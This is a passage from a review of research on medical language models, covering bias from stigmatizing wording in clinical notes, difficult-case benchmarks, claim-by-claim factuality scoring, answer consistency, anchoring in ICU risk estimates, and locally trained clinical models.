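How much this adds to racial disparities depends on how common the wording is. By Himmelstein and colleagues' figures, the racial gap would be less than one note in a hundred even if every stigmatizing note changed a decision. The broader definitions allow for a larger gap, but they also count milder wording, which may have less effect. The problem for a patient with a judgmental record is the same regardless of the average gap.

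### Whether tone explains the change

Huang and colleagues attribute the changes in decisions entirely to wording because the objective findings stayed fixed, but some replacements also change the facts. The neutral sickle cell note says that the patient "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed", while the stigmatizing note says that he "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early". The second version describes more frequent overuse and adds that he runs out early. The neutral note also gives the number of pain crises he has each year and explains that he usually needs opioids for them. The stigmatizing note replaces this with "narcotic dependent and in our ED frequently".

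A similar problem affects the cirrhosis case. The neutral note states that the patient has not drunk alcohol for 18 months, while the stigmatizing note states that he "claims" this. Abstinence can affect a decision about a liver transplant, so a careful reader might want confirmation before referring him. Both clinicians would probably be relying on the patient's word, which is why "claims" is unfair, but the model is given only one of the notes and can't determine this from it.

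The results for doubt count partly against this objection, because doubt had the largest effect on treatment and many of the doubting phrases change little except the verb. But this group also includes "poor effort with range of motion testing" in place of "limited by discomfort", which gives a different reason for the same test result. Reporting the effect of each phrase separately would show how much of the change remains when only the tone differs. The researchers also did not compare the neutral notes with equally neutral paraphrases, though random sensitivity to phrasing is unlikely to push all nine models toward less care.

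Less intensive care is also not always worse. Treatment scores higher on the scale if it is "more comprehensive" or closer to what the patient wants, but an MRI and a surgical referral may do little for someone's knee, and 4 mg of hydromorphone is a large dose. The patient with sickle cell disease takes opioids every day and may well need that much, but he is asleep and not keeping his oxygen mask on, so a clinician could reasonably start lower. The change between notes is still worrying, because the right dose should not depend on whether a nurse found the patient rude. It shows that the models are inconsistent, but it doesn't show which of their two answers is better.

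The researchers acknowledge three limitations: the four conditions leave out others with their own stigma, such as HIV and psychiatric illness; invented notes are tidier than real ones; and 21 phrases cannot cover everything clinicians write. They reply that real notes would not have let them hold the medical facts constant, and that their phrases follow categories drawn from real records. They add that a single sentence was enough to change decisions, which answers the worry that a note with 21 judgmental phrases is unrealistic. That result does not show how often this would happen in a long hospital record, where one sentence sits among many pages of other information. The 128 variants per version don't show this either, because they all repeat the same case with a different patient's details.

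The paper and the 2018 study agree on the direction of the effect, but they can't show whether models or doctors are more susceptible. The paper's experiment had no human participants, and the 2018 study used a different patient and different treatment choices. The paper still describes models as making human bias worse. Its sickle cell vignette also borrows from the 2018 one. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Broken Records* (2018) quotes almost the same line about a "narcotic-dependent" patient. The models' training text may have included that case and discussion of its lesson.

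### Attempts to reduce the effect

In the main runs, the researchers turned off extended reasoning, the working that many models can produce before answering, or set it to the minimum if it could not be turned off. A hospital might well leave it on for treatment decisions, so these runs may overstate the problem. To check, they took the most affected model for each condition and raised its reasoning to a high or maximum setting. These models were DeepSeek for sickle cell disease, Qwen for obesity, Gemini for cirrhosis and Llama for fibromyalgia.

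Extra reasoning reduced the effect on treatment but did not remove it. It helped less as the number of phrases grew, and with all 21 it gave Gemini almost no protection in the cirrhosis case. The test covered only the most affected model for each condition, so it does not show how well reasoning would work for the more resistant models.

The second method was to have the model rewrite the note in neutral language, then choose a treatment based on the rewritten version. The prompt defined the three types of stigmatizing language and told the model to keep every clinically important fact and add nothing. This worked less well than extra reasoning, and neither method improved the attitude scores much.

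Huang and colleagues infer that models struggle to recognize stigmatizing language even though it influences them. But the rewriting instructions may have made it impossible to fully undo that influence. The original sickle cell note explains that the patient had difficulty getting to an appointment, while the stigmatizing one says only that he "no-showed". A model told to add nothing cannot restore the missing detail, even if it recognizes the judgment. Asking clinicians to rewrite the same notes under the same rules would distinguish between the two explanations. If the models still recommended less care after reading the clinicians' versions, the missing facts would be the cause.

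The researchers had each model rewrite its own notes because they consider a separate language model impractical as a filter in a hospital. A small classifier like the one Harrigian and colleagues built would be cheaper to run. Unlike a rewriting model, it could flag doubtful phrases for a clinician to check against what the patient said.

Huang and colleagues want developers to address the problem in training, and they warn against using models for frontline diagnosis or contact with patients until clinicians have validated the safeguards. In the meantime, a hospital could adapt their method to its own notes. Clinicians would rewrite a sample in neutral language without changing the facts, and the hospital would check whether the model's recommendations change.

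## Testing whether medical answers are correct and consistent

A model can treat all patients alike and still give them wrong answers. The simplest test of correctness is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with agreed answers. Many medical benchmarks come from licensing exams, which the best models were passing by 2023. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Answering and Explaining Challenging Medical Questions* (2024), Chen, Fang and colleagues objected that these exams mostly test textbook knowledge, while doctors need help with patients who don't match the textbook. They also wanted to judge the models' reasoning, but few benchmarks included expert explanations to compare it with.

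### Difficult cases with known answers

The team, with Dredze as senior author, built two new question sets. JAMA Clinical Challenge contains 1,524 real cases that the JAMA family of medical journals chose for being difficult or unusual and published from 2013 to 2023. Each has a long description, a question such as "What is your diagnosis?", four options and an expert's discussion of them. Medbullets contains 308 questions from a study website, in the style of the later stages of the US licensing exam, which require more clinical reasoning than the first stage.

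The researchers compared seven models on these sets and on MedQA, an older benchmark of exam questions. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | MedQA | Medbullets | JAMA Clinical Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78.6% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Llama 3 | 76.7% | 68.5% | 66.1% |
| Meerkat (medical) | 64.2% | 56.5% | 46.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.7% | 46.1% | 48.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 53.0% | 47.7% | 48.7% |
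| MedAlpaca (medical) | 45.2% | 48.4% | 36.5% |
| Llama 2 | 39.5% | 33.1% | 44.4% |

Every model except MedAlpaca did worse on Medbullets than on MedQA. GPT-4 scored about the same on MedQA's questions from the first stage of the exam (77.8%) as on those from the later stages (79.6%), so the first-stage questions do not explain the gap. Chen and colleagues conclude that the newer Medbullets questions are harder. Another possibility is that the models had seen some of the MedQA questions in training, since MedQA's creators had collected them by March 2021.

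Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its MedQA score to 82.6% but left its JAMA score almost unchanged. The JAMA scores may understate what the models could do, because the researchers removed all images. Doctors often diagnose eye and skin conditions, the two largest categories, by sight.

These scores are out of date, since the GPT-4 in the table is from June 2023 and current models are far more capable. *MedPAIR* (2025) still uses questions from both sets to compare which details of a case physicians and models treat as relevant. But a high score today would be harder to interpret, because the cases and their answers have been online for years and may be in the models' training text. Chen and colleagues found no such problem with the models they tested.

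To test explanations, the researchers gave each model the correct answer and asked why it was better than the other options. They then hired people with advanced degrees in medicine or healthcare to rate explanations by GPT-4 and PaLM 2 for 30 Medbullets questions. GPT-4 averaged 4.45 for correctness and 4.61 for relevance, but only 3.35 for completeness, which required a convincing reason for accepting or rejecting every option. PaLM 2 scored 2.67 for completeness. Because the models already had the answer, the test measures how well they can justify a conclusion and provides little evidence of whether they could have reached it.

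The team also tried eleven automatic measures, most of which compare a model's explanation with the expert's. None agreed well with the human ratings of GPT-4. The highest correlation with correctness was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and all eleven correlations with completeness were negative. These correlations are rough because they come from only thirty questions, but they don't support replacing human raters with any of the measures.

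### Checking a long answer claim by claim

Patients don't give a chatbot four options to choose from. They get several paragraphs of advice, some of which may be right and some wrong. In the 2023 comparison with physicians, raters gave each answer a single score for quality, which can't show where the errors are. The alternative is to split an answer into claims, single statements that can each be checked, and compare every claim with a trusted source. The result is a factuality score:

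factuality score = S / N

Here N is the number of claims in the answer and S is the number that the source supports. If an answer contains 20 claims and the source supports 15, the score is 75%.

A language model usually does both the splitting and the checking. FActScore, an influential system from 2023, was designed for biographies, which are easy to split because most sentences state a fact about a named person. It checked claims against Wikipedia. VeriScore, from 2024, extracts only claims it classifies as verifiable and checks them with web searches. Medical answers are harder to split because they address the reader, raise possibilities and give advice that holds only under certain conditions. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) therefore built *MedScore*, which keeps those conditions attached to each claim and checks the claims against medical texts. Dredze is again the senior author.

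An invented example about weight loss shows what can go wrong. Suppose a chatbot writes: "If you are losing weight without trying, see your doctor soon, because it can be a sign of an overactive thyroid." A good splitter would produce two claims, that people losing weight without trying should see a doctor soon, and that such weight loss can be a sign of an overactive thyroid. A poor one might produce these:

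| Extracted claim | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| "You should see your doctor soon." | The condition is missing, so the advice now applies to everyone. |
| "It can be a sign of an overactive thyroid." | Nothing shows what "it" refers to. |
| "You have an overactive thyroid." | The chatbot never said this. |

A medical textbook would probably support both of the good claims, a score of 100%, but might support none of the bad ones, a score of zero, even though both sets come from the same chatbot sentence. Splitting errors can also raise a score, for instance if the splitter turns one safe statement into five overlapping claims that all pass.

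In the preprint of the paper, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) compared the three splitters using hand labels for the claims that each extracted from three answers:

| System | Claims extracted | Valid claims | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 19% |
| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 72% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 90% |

Most of the claims FActScore extracted were unusable, so its score for these answers would largely reflect its own extraction errors. VeriScore made few mistakes but left most of the content unchecked. MedScore found about three times as many valid claims as VeriScore and twice as many as FActScore, though more than a quarter of its claims were still faulty. These shares come from only 124 claims in three answers and could easily change on a larger sample. The ranking of the systems is more believable because the differences are large and fit each system's design.

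### How far to trust a factuality score

The choice of method can affect a score more than the quality of the answers does. Huang and colleagues scored the same chatbot answers with different combinations of splitter and checker, and the results ranged from 32% to 95%. They advise against relying on a single score and recommend adapting each step to the subject.

A company's claim that its medical chatbot is "95% factual" therefore means little unless the company also names the splitter, the source and the checking model it used. A hospital comparing two chatbots should use the same settings for both. Even then, the splitter may work better with one chatbot's style than the other's, so repeating the comparison with a second method would help show whether the ranking holds.

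A true claim can also fail if the source is out of date or doesn't cover the subject. The formula treats a claim the source doesn't mention the same as one it contradicts. A hospital may find the list of unsupported claims more useful than the score, because a clinician can read the list and decide which claims are real errors.

The most serious limit is that the score doesn't account for what an answer leaves out. A chatbot that replied "Unexplained weight loss can have many causes" would score 100% even though it didn't tell the patient to see a doctor. Every claim also counts equally, so an answer with 20 claims would score 95% whether its one error was a dangerous dose or the wrong year for a drug's approval. A test of safety would need a list of what each answer must contain and a way to weight errors by the harm they could do.

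Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, also split answers into claims, but check them against a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the relationships between them. The resulting scores agreed considerably better with clinicians' judgments than scores from other automatic methods did. The knowledge graph helps most when a claim states a clear relationship, such as that a drug causes a side effect.

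Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decide less, communicate more*, doubt that any fully automatic system can determine whether medical claims are true. They found that claims are often ambiguous and hard to connect to clinical trials, and that judgments of their truth are partly subjective. They want fact-checking to become a conversation in which the checker can find out what the person meant. That would help with the context-dependent questions that Levy and colleagues collected, because even a splitter that preserves every condition in an answer cannot add one that the chatbot left out. But a conversation about every claim would be too slow for testing thousands of answers, so researchers will still need automatic scores to choose which answers people examine.

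### Agreement between reworded questions

Checking claims requires a source, which may not exist for an unusual question. It is easier to reword the question and see whether the model changes its answer, which would be a warning sign. In 2023, Wightman, DeLucia and Dredze used the consistency of a model's answers to measure its confidence. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question in many different ways and counted how often it chose each option. If eight of ten wordings led to the same option, the model's confidence in it would be 80%.

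Confidence in a model's answer can be measured by how well its answers agree across different wordings of a question or, more commonly, by the probability it assigns to its answer to a single wording. The researchers judged both methods by calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. For example, about 80% of the answers with 80% confidence should be right. Agreement between wordings was better calibrated than the single probability. This was not a medical study, so a hospital would have to check that agreement also matches accuracy on its own questions.

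The method would suit a system that passes uncertain cases to a clinician, but it misses errors that the model makes every time. If a model has learned a rule from one state and applies it everywhere, all ten wordings may produce the same wrong answer. Agreement is also harder to measure in long replies, where two answers can recommend the same treatment but differ on the dose.

### Revising a judgment as the patient changes

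Rewording a question doesn't change the facts, so a good model should keep its answer. When a patient gets better or worse, the model should change its answer by the right amount. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) tested whether models do the latter, using the records of 2,000 intensive care patients, half of whom later needed a ventilator. At several points during each patient's stay, the models estimated the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. In one version of the test they saw only the patient's current state, and in the other they also saw their own previous estimate.

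Seeing the previous estimate made all eight models in the study less accurate on average, by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points, and larger models were not consistently better. For the main model, Qwen3-8B, the average error rose by 3.6 points. Its later estimates became less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%, and the rest were unchanged. The previous estimate also raised Qwen's predictions by 9.5 points on average, which may account for part of the added error, since a higher estimate is less accurate for every patient who did not need a ventilator.

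The researchers isolated the effect by keeping the patient's current state fixed and replacing the previous estimate with a number of their choosing. Raising that number from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 points. In a similar experiment on the need for drugs that raise blood pressure, the difference was 24 points. An earlier assessment can reasonably influence a new one, because it may reflect information that the current data lacks, but these numbers were arbitrary and the models had no reliable way to discount them. A mistaken estimate early in a hospital stay could therefore distort later ones.

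The researchers also changed the breathing measurements while keeping the previous estimate fixed. Qwen's estimate almost always moved in the right direction, and moved further when the change was larger. But strong signs of worsening raised it by 45 points, while equally strong signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. This is partly because an estimate of 20%, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. After Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this, the imbalance remained for moderate and strong changes but reversed slightly for subtle ones. The imbalance isn't necessarily a mistake, because a fall in oxygen may be more informative about a patient's risk than an equal rise.

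A greater weakness is that Qwen was poor at the task. When it compared a patient who would need a ventilator within a day with one who would not, it gave the first a higher risk only about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All eight models were also small by current standards, so the results can't show how the leading models behave. The experiment is easy to repeat, though, and any hospital that feeds a model's earlier conclusions back into it should compare the results with those of an assessment made without them.

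Telling the models to consider the evidence first, or not to anchor on the earlier estimate, did not solve the problem. Zeng and Zhang had more success with a rule that accepted a revision only when the breathing measurements supported it. Fewer revisions were accepted, but they were more reliable.

### Performance on a new hospital's notes

A model that passes these tests on public data may still perform poorly on a particular hospital's records. Clinical notes are full of abbreviations and local conventions, so training on notes may give a model an advantage. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) supports this, reporting that specialized clinical models can outperform larger general ones. But hospitals rarely release notes, so researchers often train and test clinical models on the same public collection from Boston, and a model may do well because it has learned that hospital's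 writing conventions.

In *An Eye on Clinical BERT*, Harrigian, Tang and colleagues (2023) in Dredze's group tested how correctly models they had trained could identify details in notes about diabetic eye disease, such as which eye a condition affected and how severe it was. The task depends heavily on context. In the paper's sample note, a keyword search had flagged "MI" in the phrase "after vacation to MI" as a heart attack (myocardial infarction), when it meant Michigan. Two eye specialists labeled notes from 736 visits to provide the correct answers.

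The researchers compared ordinary BERT with Clinical BERT, which had received extra training on intensive care notes. After training on the labeled examples, the two models had average F1 scores of 0.75 and 0.74, so the intensive care notes made little difference. Further training on unlabeled notes from the hospital's other eye patients raised both scores to 0.82. A model trained from scratch on those eye notes, with a vocabulary built from them, reached 0.81, so earlier training on other text added little.

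But a locally trained model can reveal personal information from the notes used to train it, so Harrigian and colleagues did not release theirs. They studied only one hospital system and two small models with the same design, so a large current model might need less local training.

*Are Clinical T5 Models Better for Clinical Text?* (Li, Harrigian and colleagues, 2024) found much the same with a different family of models. It compared two versions of Google's T5 trained on the Boston notes with three general versions. On tests drawn from the same Boston collection, the best clinical model had only a small lead over FLAN-T5, a general version trained to follow instructions for many tasks. It beat FLAN-T5 by a statistically significant margin on only one measure, questions about radiology reports, where it scored 73.4 out of 100 against 70.6. It did worse than FLAN-T5 on medical journal articles,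 scoring 79.1 against 84.4 on one test of finding disease names.

The clinical models did worse than the general ones at detecting stigmatizing language in another hospital system's notes. Li and colleagues conclude that the clinical models had fitted the Boston notes too closely. FLAN-T5, a general model, also did especially well on clinical tasks with few labeled examples, which is the usual situation for a hospital starting a new project. Li and colleagues recommend adapting general models with new labeled data rather than training clinical models from scratch. The label "clinical" is therefore weak evidence of a product's quality, and a hospital could better compare products by testing them on a few hundred of its own notes, labeled by its own staff.
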